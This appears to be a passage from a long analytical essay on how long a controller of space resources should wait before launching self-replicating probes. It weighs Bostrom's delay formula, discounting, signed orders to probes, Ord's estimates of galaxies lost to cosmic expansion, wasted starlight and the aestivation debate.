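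The 97 per cent threshold mentioned earlier comes from its simplest case, a choice between launching now and never launching, in which a chance x of killing everyone is worth taking if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The paper then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces that chance. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

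t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the result is zero or less, they should launch at once.

Suppose p₀ is 50 per cent. If research cuts the danger by 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because too many people would die before the wait did much good. At 10 per cent a year, the best delay is a little over nine years, after which the launch still has about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. At 50 per cent a year, the best delay is about four years, because the danger falls so fast that a longer wait adds little. Across his tables, Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the initial danger is very high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Otherwise, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

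In a fuller version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers can test the finished system directly. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In the basic model, impatience favours a later launch, because discounting reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would bring but not the weight given to the risk of dying on launch day. In the nine-year example, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year lengthens the best delay to about eleven years. The effect reverses if life after the launch is sufficiently better as well as longer, because an impatient person then minds every year spent without the improvement. If life afterwards is twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the best delay from about nine years to under seven.

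Most of the reason to hurry in this model comes from deaths that the launch would prevent, and a controller deciding about space already has the medicine to prevent them. If the death rate is the same before and after launch (m₀ = m₁), the denominator in the formula is zero and the best delay has no limit, because nobody should risk their life for longevity they already have. Bostrom finds that even people who had stopped dying might launch before very long if they were impatient and expected life to become much better afterwards. But sending probes to other galaxies would do almost nothing for daily life on Earth, so a comfortable, selfish controller wouldn't have that reason to hurry either.

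Such a controller may keep putting the launch off. Bostrom mentions a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water, and whose reluctance would imply a discount rate of around 50 per cent a minute. Decision-makers could likewise decide "not today" each time a launch date came round. He writes that competition would probably stop this, but a single dominant actor might keep delaying indefinitely. A controller of space resources is in that position, and if launching the fleet involves any expense or danger now for results much later, strong impatience is a reason to postpone it.

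Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers, and he has not published an equivalent analysis for people who also care about future generations. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit and others objected that people alive today want more than years of healthy life, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered and regards it as one part of a more plausible, more complicated view. The objection applies equally to the selfish controller. Someone who cares only about what they will live to see is a useful limiting case, but it does not describe a ruler who cares about their grandchildren.

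### Aims with a short horizon

A controller may care about things that will outlast them and still want those things soon, such as a monument that their contemporaries will admire, the victory of a creed, or estates for the followers who put them in power. The simplest way to represent this impatience is as a yearly discount rate, which is δ in the rule for deciding when to wait.

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a result 500 years away has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the same result today. Reflection would have to make the result about 150 times better to justify a delay that long. A 10 per cent improvement would justify it only if the discount rate were below about 0.02 per cent a year. Someone with a rate that low cares about the next century 98 per cent as much as about the present one.

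| Controller | Yearly discount | Weight of a result 500 years away | Longest wait that a 10% gain repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial maximizer | none | 100% | over 400 million years |
| Expects to live 1,400 years | 0.07% | 70% | 133 years |
| Mildly impatient | 1% | 0.7% | 10 years |
| Expects to live 40 years | 2.5% | 0.0004% | 4 years |

A ruler who cares about their descendants can still discount the future steeply. If they care half as much about each generation as about the one before, and generations are 30 years apart, their discount rate is about 2.3 per cent a year, nearly the same as that of someone who cares only about their own 40 remaining years.

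A constant discount rate fits some of these aims badly. Rewards for followers have something closer to a deadline, because they serve no purpose once the followers die. The leaders of a creed can be very patient. If they want every galaxy converted eventually and do not mind when, they have little or no discount rate, and if they refuse to wait, it is because they think they have nothing left to learn. A ruler who wants a legacy as the one who sent humanity to the stars may achieve it on launch day and not care what the probes do a billion years later.

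A controller who discounts the future steeply enough to reject a 500-year wait has effectively no reason to care about other galaxies. At the break-even rate of 0.02 per cent, an event in Andromeda at the earliest possible date, 2.5 million years from now, has a weight of less than one part in 10²⁰⁰. Such a controller must therefore be hurrying for the nearer stars or the glory of the launch, and neither requires them to decide what anyone will eventually do with the rest of the universe.

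### How cheaply an indifferent controller could defer

This lets us answer the selfish controller without trying to change what they want. If they don't care about distant galaxies, they lose nothing by leaving the fate of those galaxies undecided, and they can still have everything they want at home now.

A controller with such aims could pursue them on a grand scale within the Milky Way. It has more than a hundred billion stars, enough to give each of a million followers a hundred thousand. The controller could send a spectacular fleet to the nearest thousand systems, put up monuments, and live for as long as medicine allows. They would only have to order that nothing leave the galaxy until some later body had worked out what to do with the other galaxies. The order might put one ten-millionth of them out of reach, but this controller doesn't want them.

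An impartial maximizer would gladly accept this arrangement. On MacAskill's figures, the Milky Way is one 20-billionth of what such an agent hopes for, so it would lose less by giving up the galaxy than by waiting a year. Forethought describes a similar bargain between two groups. One turns the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, while the other fills the remaining galaxies according to total utilitarianism. Each gets a future very close to the best it could imagine, and neither has to convert the other. People who differ in patience can also trade, with those who want resources soon taking the near ones and leaving the far ones to those who don't mind waiting.

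The controller might even slightly prefer to wait. They may live for centuries, and their wants may change. Forethought's reasoning about wealth suggests that once their personal wants are met, they may become interested in the galaxies, and they would then be glad not to have given them away. If they care even faintly about morality, or would like to please an adviser who does, that could also be enough to make them wait when they have no reason not to.

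But a controller who doesn't care what happens to the galaxies would need very little reason to stop waiting. Such a controller loses nothing by leaving the galaxies undecided, but also loses nothing by handing Andromeda to a loyal general, letting a favourite sect send out missionaries, or launching probes with whatever instructions an engineer happened to have ready. The controller has no reason to check any of these plans, so flattery could be enough to get one approved.

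The two options also differ because a single careless decision is enough to give the distant galaxies away, while deferral requires the controller to avoid such a decision for 500 years. If an indifferent controller has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving the galaxies away on a whim, the chance that their fate is still undecided after 500 years is under 1 per cent. Even with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, it is only about 61 per cent.

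Bargaining may not provide much protection, because it requires the other side to have something to offer. In Forethought's example, each group starts with some power, and the essay lists concentrated power among the main obstacles that could keep such trades from leading to a good future. Someone who already controls everything has little reason to trade, so people who want the galaxies kept open would have to ask for a favour, as would people who want to settle them immediately.

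Self-interest gives the controller one good reason to refuse would-be settlers, since independent colonies could become rivals that are hard to dislodge. Even a controller who wanted nothing from space might therefore forbid anyone else to go there. As a by-product of the controller's security, the ban would leave the use of the galaxies undecided, but only as long as the controller felt threatened by settlers. A fleet of obedient machines with a badly chosen goal might not look like a threat.

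A binding commitment would remove the danger of a later whim, and it may be best to ask for one early. Forethought points out that bargains made now could turn out quite differently from those made after people have become very rich. People who still lack the goods that satisfy them quickly can settle for those. Once they have them, any further wants may grow in proportion to resources and be much harder to satisfy. A future controller might therefore readily promise to give away the distant galaxies before gaining power, or soon after, but refuse once they had started acquiring them. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts, which would hold the controller to such a promise but also to a gift they had made without thinking.

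## The case for expanding at once and deciding later

A controller may be able to launch probes now and decide later what the resources are for, if the probes can hold what they claim until it transmits its decision. An impatient ruler could then launch this year, and an impartial maximizer could reflect for 500 years without losing the galaxies at the edge of its reach.

Probes could carry instructions to stop and listen for a message without travelling more slowly. A self-replicating probe already has to carry enough knowledge to navigate, build industry and copy itself, so the extra instructions would add almost nothing to its weight. The plan works only if the message reaches the probes in time and they still obey it.

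### When the decision overtakes the probes

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, so it gains on any probe that left before it. Suppose a probe travels at a fraction f of light speed and the signal follows T years later. After t years the probe has gone ft light years and the signal has gone t − T. They draw level when t = T/(1 − f), at a distance from home, in light years, of

fT / (1 − f)

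A light-speed signal sent 500 years after a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed catches up with it 49,500 light years away, 50,000 years after the probe's launch. The formula for this distance still holds in an expanding universe if the distances are comoving. As Ord explains, a craft travelling at a constant fraction f of light speed always covers f times the comoving distance that light does.

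| Time spent deciding | Overtakes a probe at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 light years | 20 light years | 495 light years |
| 500 years | 500 light years | 2,000 light years | 49,500 light years |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 light years | 40,000 light years | 990,000 light years |
| 1 million years | 1 million light years | 4 million light years | 99 million light years |

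People have seriously proposed even the longer delays. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes one suggestion of "perhaps tens of thousands of years".

A decision sent out after 500 years of reflection would overtake every fast probe bound for the far edge of the Milky Way or for another large galaxy. Only probes sent to nearer stars would have to wait on arrival. A probe at the centre of the galaxy, some 26,000 light years away, would wait about 240 years, and one at the nearest star would wait almost the full 500.

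A message can also arrive too early. If the controller sent its decision only once, after 500 years, it would pass through Andromeda almost 25,000 years before the probe got there. The probe could try to receive the message in flight, but a craft built around a 30-gram replicator, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg designed, has little room for an antenna. Otherwise, someone has to keep repeating the message until a transmission arrives at the same time as the probe. For a probe travelling at a fraction f of the speed of light to a destination D light years away, that transmission must be sent D(1 − f)/f years after launch, which is about 25,000 years for Andromeda and ten million years for a galaxy a billion light years away. The controller could take that long to decide about those galaxies, but its successors or its machines would have to keep a transmitter running and guard the message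 against tampering the whole time.

A second fleet could carry the decision instead. If it left 500 years after the first and flew as fast, it would arrive 500 years later at all but about 1,500 of the 20 billion galaxies, which would have slipped out of range in the meantime. For an impartial maximizer, the physical benefit of launching before the decision is therefore only those 1,500 galaxies and the fuel that stars elsewhere would burn in the extra 500 years. On Ord's figures, a probe would need more than 100 billion years to reach those galaxies.

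### Galaxies that can never report back

Light that leaves today and must come back can travel only half as far out as light that never returns. Ord therefore puts the farthest point from which anything could return, or send a signal home, at about 8.25 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so for about seven-eighths of the galaxies in the affectable universe, an order could arrive but no confirmation could ever come back.

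A controller could receive a report from a probe sent at 99 per cent of light speed only if the probe stopped within about 8.2 billion light years. To correct a mistake, the controller would then have to send a new order out to the probe, which could reach it only within about 5.5 billion light years. That region contains about 4 per cent of the galaxies such probes could reach. Between 5.5 and 8.2 billion light years, the controller could learn of a mistake but not correct it.

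Waiting 500 years before the launch would barely change these limits. But if the controller decides first, each probe leaves with its instructions, and the controller can test the same machines and instructions on nearby stars beforehand. Probes launched before the decision have to receive and carry out an order not yet written, usually in places from which no news of the result can reach home.

Neighbouring outposts could do some of the checking. Ord expects that nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before the expansion of space separates them for good. Outposts might catch a neighbour that had misread its orders, but not an error they all shared. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste once outposts lose contact.

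### Thinking on the way and settling nearby first

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Kao suggests holding the long reflection during the journey. Travellers will spend thousands or even billions of years between stars, with few resources to waste and the freedom to organise their society as they like. If they concluded that settling space was wrong, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

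The travellers would certainly have time to decide, since at 99 per cent of light speed the trip to Andromeda would last about 360,000 years for those on board. Turning back would be harder, because a ship that relied on a fixed launcher to accelerate and carried fuel only for braking could not reverse in mid-flight. It would have to stop at its destination and refuel there, which is much of what the travellers would have decided against. Each crew would also decide separately. If nine crews in ten destroyed themselves out of moral doubt, the tenth would still settle the galaxies, so the outcome would depend on the crews with the least doubt.

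The controller could also send slow probes and catch them later with fast ones. A faster ship can physically replace a probe, so the controller would not have to rely on the probe to respond to a message. If the first fleet flew at 80 per cent of light speed and the second left 500 years later at 99 per cent, the second would take the lead about 2,100 light years from home. Beyond that distance, the slow fleet would be useful only as insurance against a disaster that prevented the fast one from leaving, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures it would reach fewer than a fifth as many galaxies.

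Sandberg's strategy of taking nearby resources first combines more easily with reflection. In his example, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. One has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and flies there directly at 83 per cent of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The other stops to gather energy first. It loses if it gathers for less than seven years, because it has too little extra energy, or for more than 40, because its rival's head start is too long. It spreads at 55 per cent of light speed while gathering, so it never has to go more than 22 light years from home before its final dash.

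A controller without rivals has no such deadline, so it could make the gathering stage last as long as the reflection. In 500 years, probes at that speed would spread 275 light years. At the density Sandberg assumes, they would find about 350,000 solar systems' worth of resources, a few millionths of what the Milky Way contains. Every outpost could report home and receive corrections within a few centuries. The controller would then launch the long-range fleet with its decision made and far more energy available. This plan would still lose one ten-millionth of the galaxies, but the controller could settle some stars immediately and still be able to correct all its probes.

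It would also partly satisfy the reader of *For A Deep Reflection* who wanted moral thinking to run alongside expansion so that experience could correct that thinking. Outposts could try different ways of living and report the results. Nearby stars are enough for this, because reports from distant galaxies would take millions of years to arrive or would never arrive.

### How long the thinking would take

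All these plans assume that reflection takes much longer than preparing a launch. An exchange in the comments on Paul Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* gives reason to doubt this. The essay proposes that people let AI systems compete for money and power on their behalf while the people separately work out what they want, and then direct the AI to use what it has gained. Launching now and giving instructions later applies the same idea to galaxies.

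A commenter asked how the proposal would handle expansion into space, since competition would push everyone to launch as fast as possible and some ships would soon be too far away to take part in any discussion. The commenter suggested that people could pause before expanding, or finish deliberating first. They could also load each ship with digital copies of its owners, or of everyone those owners might want to consult, and let the copies work out what bargain people on Earth would have struck. Or they could send the ships ahead and have them obey only instructions signed with a secret code.

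Christiano was broadly optimistic about all of these but doubted that anyone would need the last. With mature technology, deliberation might run about a million times faster than in biological humans, so 500 years of thought would take less than five hours, while expansion would take decades to millennia. Christiano also guessed that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the value. That is five times Ord's figure for lost galaxies, but it still makes a delay of a year or two unimportant.

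The commenter replied that any process relying on biological humans would be much slower, perhaps slow enough for the fastest possible expansion to begin first. Christiano agreed that such deliberation "would need to happen late" and was unsure how much time people would have for it. In the essay, Christiano had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but now thought even that might be unrealistic. Christiano guessed, without much confidence, that fast negotiations would first guarantee everyone a share, and that many people would then take years or decades to decide what to do with theirs.

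Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even without AI that improves its own software, and even if computing power stops growing. If moral reflection sped up only as much, 500 years of it would still take 50. But Forethought also imagines each person running billions of personal reflection processes, each simulating what that person would think after millions of years. *The most important thing we'll ever do* calls for superintelligent AI philosophers to spend a long time on ethics before anyone takes over space, but if reflection were that fast, people on Earth might hardly notice the delay.

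Getting a human to accept the answer could take longer than finding it. Forethought compares the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Someone may refuse to be guided by a version of themselves that has thought for a million years and seems alien. And if their simulated selves start from different assumptions, or reflect in different ways, they may never agree. A controller that was itself an AI might be able to adopt its own conclusions at once, but a human ruler would need time to be persuaded, and one who wanted the consent of a whole population would need much longer.

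Speed does not guarantee quality either. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's essay, wondered whether human deliberation has progressed this far only because competition weeded out bad ways of thinking. Dai expected people to lose more than half of all potential value by failing to deliberate well. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10 per cent through failures that the wisest people now alive could avoid and another 10 per cent through ones that are harder to avoid. A controller has no competitors, so if Dai is right, deliberating a million times faster might just bring it to the wrong answer sooner.

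The thinking therefore probably wouldn't require centuries of waiting, though human agreement might. An early launch achieves less if the thinking is fast. If the decision took five years, launching first would save about 15 galaxies. It might save none, because Christiano expects nobody to leave the solar system until spacecraft are extremely advanced. But the same AI would also speed up engineering, and the fleet could still be ready before the decision, because nobody can test a theory of value the way engineers can test an engine.

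### What a controller decides by launching

A controller that launches first still has to make some lasting decisions before the fleet leaves. It must choose whose orders the probes will obey, how much of each star they may use while they wait, and what they should do if they find life or if no message ever comes. If the probes waited forever, the galaxy would go unused, but if they acted after a deadline, they would act on whatever the controller believed before it had reflected.

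One forged order could redirect billions of galaxies. Digital signatures offer some protection. Each probe would carry a public key that could check orders but not sign them, and only the holder of the matching secret key could sign a valid order. The secret key would have to stay safe for as long as the probes listened for orders, which could be millions of years. Christiano thought the main drawback of sending instructions from home was that anyone who compromised the people there would also gain power over their descendants abroad. Advances in mathematics could also break the signature scheme. The controller could not then safely replace it by radio, because a forger who had broken the old scheme could sign a replacement too. Requiring signatures from many separate holders would make theft harder, but would also make it more likely that one day nobody could send a valid order.

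Deciding how much an order may change raises a similar problem. If a valid message can replace all of a probe's software, the controller keeps every option open, but a thief who can send valid messages would have the same options. If a probe accepts only choices from a fixed list, a thief can do less harm, but the controller has to write the list before reflecting.

The probes must also keep their instructions intact. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) says the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman worried that copying errors might lead probes to destroy their makers or turn the whole galaxy into more probes. It argues that a checksum, a short number that changes if the data change, could be enough to stop a faulty copy from ever working. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes several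 layers of error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations of probes.

These measures protect data better than they protect machinery. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that cutting, welding and weighing are never perfectly accurate, so each generation of probes may be a little worse than the last even if the software never changes. Such physical decay would more often stop a probe from reproducing than make it disobey its instructions. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers a more dangerous fault, in which a mutated probe no longer recognises its own kind and starts to feed on the others. The paper notes that cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves, but that this safeguard sometimes fails, which can lead to cancer.

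A fleet launched straight at its targets would avoid much of this trouble because, as Sandberg observes, such long-range settlement takes only a few generations. Isolated failures would then hardly matter. Suppose one probe is sent to each of the 10²² or so stars within reach, and each probe has a one-in-a-trillion chance of going wrong. About ten billion probes would fail, but as long as the failures did not spread, they would waste only a trillionth of the resources.

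A flaw in the shared design is far more dangerous. Launching first saves about one ten-millionth of the resources, so an impartial maximizer should wait if launching first adds more than a one-in-ten-million chance that the whole fleet will misuse what it claims. No engineer could be that sure of a machine that must follow orders millions of years from now that have not yet been written. The controller could limit the risk by sending early probes only towards the 1,500 or so galaxies that are about to become unreachable. If those probes did not stop on the way, a flaw would do little damage beyond the galaxies that waiting would have lost anyway, but this plan would take a great deal of effort for a tiny gain.

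Some philosophers want much stronger guarantees. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), Caleb argues that nobody should send out self-replicating probes, found colonies that can expand further, or seed other planets with microbes until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. A fleet ordered only to claim stars might nearly meet that demand, if its makers could show that it would never do anything else.

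MacAskill's case for delay is partly about who gets to decide. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he says that people do not yet have the wisdom to settle how space resources should be used. He suggests allowing only missions beyond the solar system that others can verify as scientific, as an alternative to requiring international agreement for such travel. He worries partly that seizing resources early could make one country or company dominant. That is no longer a reason to wait once a controller exists, but his wish to keep options open still applies. Launching a fleet that obeys one secret key leaves open how the galaxies will be used but settles who will decide. If the controller keeps the probes at home, it can still change its mind about both.

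Early probes would be worth far more if the controller might not survive the period of reflection. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a disaster destroys civilisation at home during the 500 years, and that probes already on their way would then follow default instructions worth a tenth of the ideal. Launching first would add 0.5 per cent to the expected value, about 50,000 times the value of the galaxies it saves. The controller would have to write those instructions before it had finished deliberating, and they would protect only against destruction, since a usurper who seized the transmitter and the secret key would control the fleet.

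## How much is physically lost during a delay

The figure of one part in five billion a year for the resource loss rate, λ, comes from the geometry of the affectable universe and includes only the galaxies that move out of reach. It leaves out the fuel that stars burn while a controller waits, and the possibility that the same resources might achieve more or less if the controller uses them later.

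### Galaxies moving out of reach

Light emitted at the Big Bang could eventually cover a comoving distance of about 62.9 billion light years. Ord calculates that it has covered 46.4 billion light years in the 13.8 billion years since. The remaining 16.5 billion light years are R, the radius of the affectable universe.

Next year the remaining distance will be one light year shorter. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small percentage change in the radius changes the volume by three times that percentage:

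λ = 3 / R = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion per year

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. He estimates that the region contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. About three therefore pass out of reach each year. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that is roughly 10,000 stars a second.

The losses are uneven because gravity holds many galaxies together in groups and clusters, and a whole cluster crosses the boundary at about the same time. A controller might lose nothing for years and then lose a thousand galaxies at once. Ord's estimates for longer delays average over these variations.

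| Delay | Share of galaxies lost | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20 billion |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% | 19.996 billion |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% | 19.96 billion |
| 100 million years | about 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% | 55 |

The 55 galaxies in the last row are the Local Group, the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours.

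The percentage lost each year hardly changes over this period. As space expands, each year of delay removes a thinner shell from the comoving grid, but the remaining region is also smaller. The fraction lost each year is always 3 divided by the region's radius in ordinary light years, and that radius grows only from 16.5 billion to about 17.3 billion. The rate therefore falls slightly, from one part in 5.5 billion now to one part in 5.8 billion in the distant future. The rule for deciding when to wait can treat λ as constant with little error.

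Slower spacecraft lose almost the same share of the galaxies they could reach. A craft that averages a fraction f of light speed can reach a distance of f × R, and a year's delay shortens that distance by f light years, so f cancels out of the share lost. At 10 per cent of light speed, a controller could reach a thousandth as many galaxies as at light speed and would lose about one every 300 years. Ord finds that the percentages hold for speeds down to about 2 per cent of light speed. Slower craft could not travel far enough for matter to look evenly spread, so their losses would depend on where the nearest galaxies are. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, a craft leaving Earth could not escape the Milky Way.

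The galaxies that a delay puts out of reach are the ones that would take longest to settle. Travelling at light speed, a fleet could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion, but those at the edge would take longer. By then many of their stars would have burnt out. If a galaxy is worth less when settlers arrive late, the share of value lost is smaller than the share of galaxies lost.

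### An estimate from the age of the universe

A much simpler argument gives a similar answer. In *Astronomical waste*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, Christiano (2013) reasoned that if the universe is at least ten billion years old, its accessible value should fall by no more than about one part in ten billion a year. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste presents this as the rate to expect before looking at the evidence. Whatever is wearing the universe down has left a great deal intact after some ten billion years, so it would be a strange coincidence if most of the rest disappeared in the next few thousand. The entry adds that the observed expansion of space and the burning of stars seem to fit this expectation.

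Ord's rate for the loss of galaxies is nearly twice Christiano's supposed maximum. The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion a year, which is within that maximum, but the volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast. Christiano's argument uses only an age, so it can't be expected to be more accurate than this.

It has the advantage of also covering slow processes that nobody has thought of. It is less reassuring about a process that starts suddenly, or one so destructive that nobody would survive to observe it.

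Christiano later guessed that delay loses a billionth a year, ten times the 2013 figure. Christiano gave no derivation and was estimating the loss to society as a whole, which could include more than lost galaxies and wasted starlight. Even at that rate, a 500-year delay would lose only one part in two million.

### Stars that burn in the meantime

Stars that nobody has reached keep shining and their energy goes unused, which Bostrom described as suns heating empty rooms. The amount wasted depends on how much energy a controller could otherwise have extracted from them.

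The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Its mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules (E = mc²). The Sun therefore radiates about 7 parts in 10¹⁴ of its mass-energy each year.

A controller that could use only sunlight would lose a much larger share of the energy available to it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star like the Sun radiates just under 0.07 per cent of its mass over a lifetime of ten billion years. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen into helium would release several times as much, because a star of its size leaves most of its hydrogen unburnt. Matter spiralling into a black hole could release even more energy as it heats up and gives off light. Ord puts the amount at 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass.

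| What the controller can use | Share of the Sun's mass-energy | Loss from a year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The light it emits in its lifetime | 0.07% | 1 part in 10 billion |
| Fusion of all its hydrogen | 0.5% | 1 part in 70 billion |
| Its light, then the energy from dropping the remains into a black hole | 5.8% | 1 part in 860 billion |
| All its mass | 100% | 1 part in 15 trillion |

If starlight were the only usable energy, the loss from wasted starlight would be about half the loss from receding galaxies. Together they would raise λ to roughly one part in 3.5 billion a year. With any of the more advanced technologies, wasted starlight would add less than a tenth to the loss from receding galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that fusion in stars is not a major waste of energy if a civilisation can convert mass into energy by other means.

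Even the first row probably overstates the loss in distant galaxies. Most of the Sun-like stars now shining there will have burned out before any probe arrives, whether or not the controller waits. With a 500-year delay, the stars still burning when the probe arrives will have burned for 500 years longer. Many of them will be small red dwarfs, which can last for trillions of years, so they will lose very little of their fuel in that time.

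Other natural processes also waste matter, but slowly. About 2.5 per cent of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes, according to Sandberg and colleagues, and collisions between galaxies throw gas and stars into the space between them. Winds driven by star formation blow gas out of galaxies, although large galaxies probably lose less than 4 per cent of it for good. Burning stars are also useful because they turn hydrogen and helium into heavier elements that may be better for building computers.

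Ord notes that 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or the extremely thin gas between galaxies. A controller that learned to use even a modest part of this matter would have still less reason to worry about starlight lost during a delay.

### Lives postponed and lives lost

Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives a second is an estimate of what the starlight now going to waste could support. That light cannot be recovered, so a civilisation that could have captured it loses those lives. But the loss does not include everyone who might have lived in the galaxies during a 500-year delay, because many of them would have used resources that will still be there afterwards.

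Suppose a cloud of hydrogen holds enough fuel to support ten billion people for ten billion years. If the controller waits 500 years while the cloud drifts in space, the settlers can start and finish 500 years later, and just as many people will live. If the hydrogen is instead in a star burning at a rate that would exhaust it in ten billion years, the settlers lose one part in 20 million of the fuel, and the same share of the lives.

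An impartial maximizer cares only about this permanent loss. A controller who wants the lives to happen soon also cares about the postponement, but the discount rate, δ, already accounts for that. Including postponed lives in λ would count the postponement twice.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggested that a civilisation could perform enormously more computations by delaying its use of resources. If it wanted to maximise computation, it would first spread out and claim its resources, then lie dormant until the universe was much colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offer it as one reason why astronomers have seen no aliens.

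Their argument uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by using steps that can be run backwards, but it still has to erase some bits to correct errors. Erasing a bit takes the least energy when the heat goes to the coldest place available, which in the long run will be the background radiation that fills space. That radiation is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will cool as space expands, reaching a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years.

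A joule would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. On that basis, the Earth's mass-energy alone would eventually support more computation than the entire observable universe would if someone used it all now.

Practical limits would reduce the gain from waiting. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, most errors in the computer's memory would come from quantum effects that further cooling does not prevent. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule would power about 270 million times as much computation as it does now. Sandberg and colleagues also calculate that at the lowest temperatures, a computer the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from erasing a single bit.

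Aestivation would be a reason to delay using resources, but not to delay claiming them. A controller that kept its probes at home for a trillion years could reach only the Local Group. If waiting made resources 10³⁰ times more useful, using the Local Group then would still be better than using all 20 billion galaxies now. But launching early and using everything late would be several hundred million times better than launching late.

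The bonus itself is doubtful. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a computer needs negentropy to erase bits. Negentropy is the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. They think Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assumed that a computer has to release its disorder into that radiation, when it could transfer the disorder to other matter.

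For example, a civilisation with one hot object and one cold one could run an engine on the heat flowing between them. The engine could power a machine that erases bits and moves the disorder into the colder object, until both objects reached the same temperature. The number of bits erased would depend on how far from balance the objects started. The background radiation plays no part, so it makes no difference how cold the sky has become. Bennett and colleagues say the same reasoning applies to any project that uses up negentropy, such as a galaxy-scale work of art.

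Waiting for the universe to cool would help only once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to a uniform temperature. Even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in a large container, let the radiation outside grow colder, and use the temperature difference. The universe today is full of hot stars and cold gas, so it is very far from the state in which waiting would help.

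The rebuttal seems right about the thermodynamics, although Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits features of an expanding universe that could undermine both sides' conclusions. If they are right, a controller can't expect a colder universe to make up for the resources lost during a delay. They see a reason to take control of matter early, before natural processes waste its negentropy. But those processes mostly take millions or billions of years, so they give a controller little reason to avoid a delay of a few centuries.

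### If dark energy is changing

Ord's calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM. In this model, dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space, has the same density everywhere and at all times. Ord classifies the alternatives by w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. In the standard model, w is exactly −1.

If w differs from −1, the formula λ = 3/R still holds, but R changes. With Ord's other figures unchanged, a w of −0.9 makes R about 19.5 billion light years, which lowers λ to one part in 6.5 billion. A w of −1.1 makes R about 14.3 billion light years, which raises λ to one part in 4.8 billion. Ord says that measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1, so a constant w anywhere in that range would barely change how much is lost by waiting.

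If w had a more extreme value, above −1/3, the expansion of space would stop accelerating. A civilisation could then eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and delay would put none of them permanently out of reach. Ord doubts that this would make the usable resources infinite, partly because most matter may have decayed before anyone could get to it.

If w stayed below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, an event called the Big Rip. Ord warns that a civilisation might then have to be much less patient. But with w at −1.1, the Big Rip would be about 115 billion years away, and a 500-year delay would use up less than five parts in a billion of the remaining time.

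Recent observations suggest that w may be changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how space has expanded. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a model with changing dark energy fitted DESI's map, combined with other data, better than the standard model did. The evidence suggested that dark energy may be weakening, but fell short of the usual threshold for a discovery.

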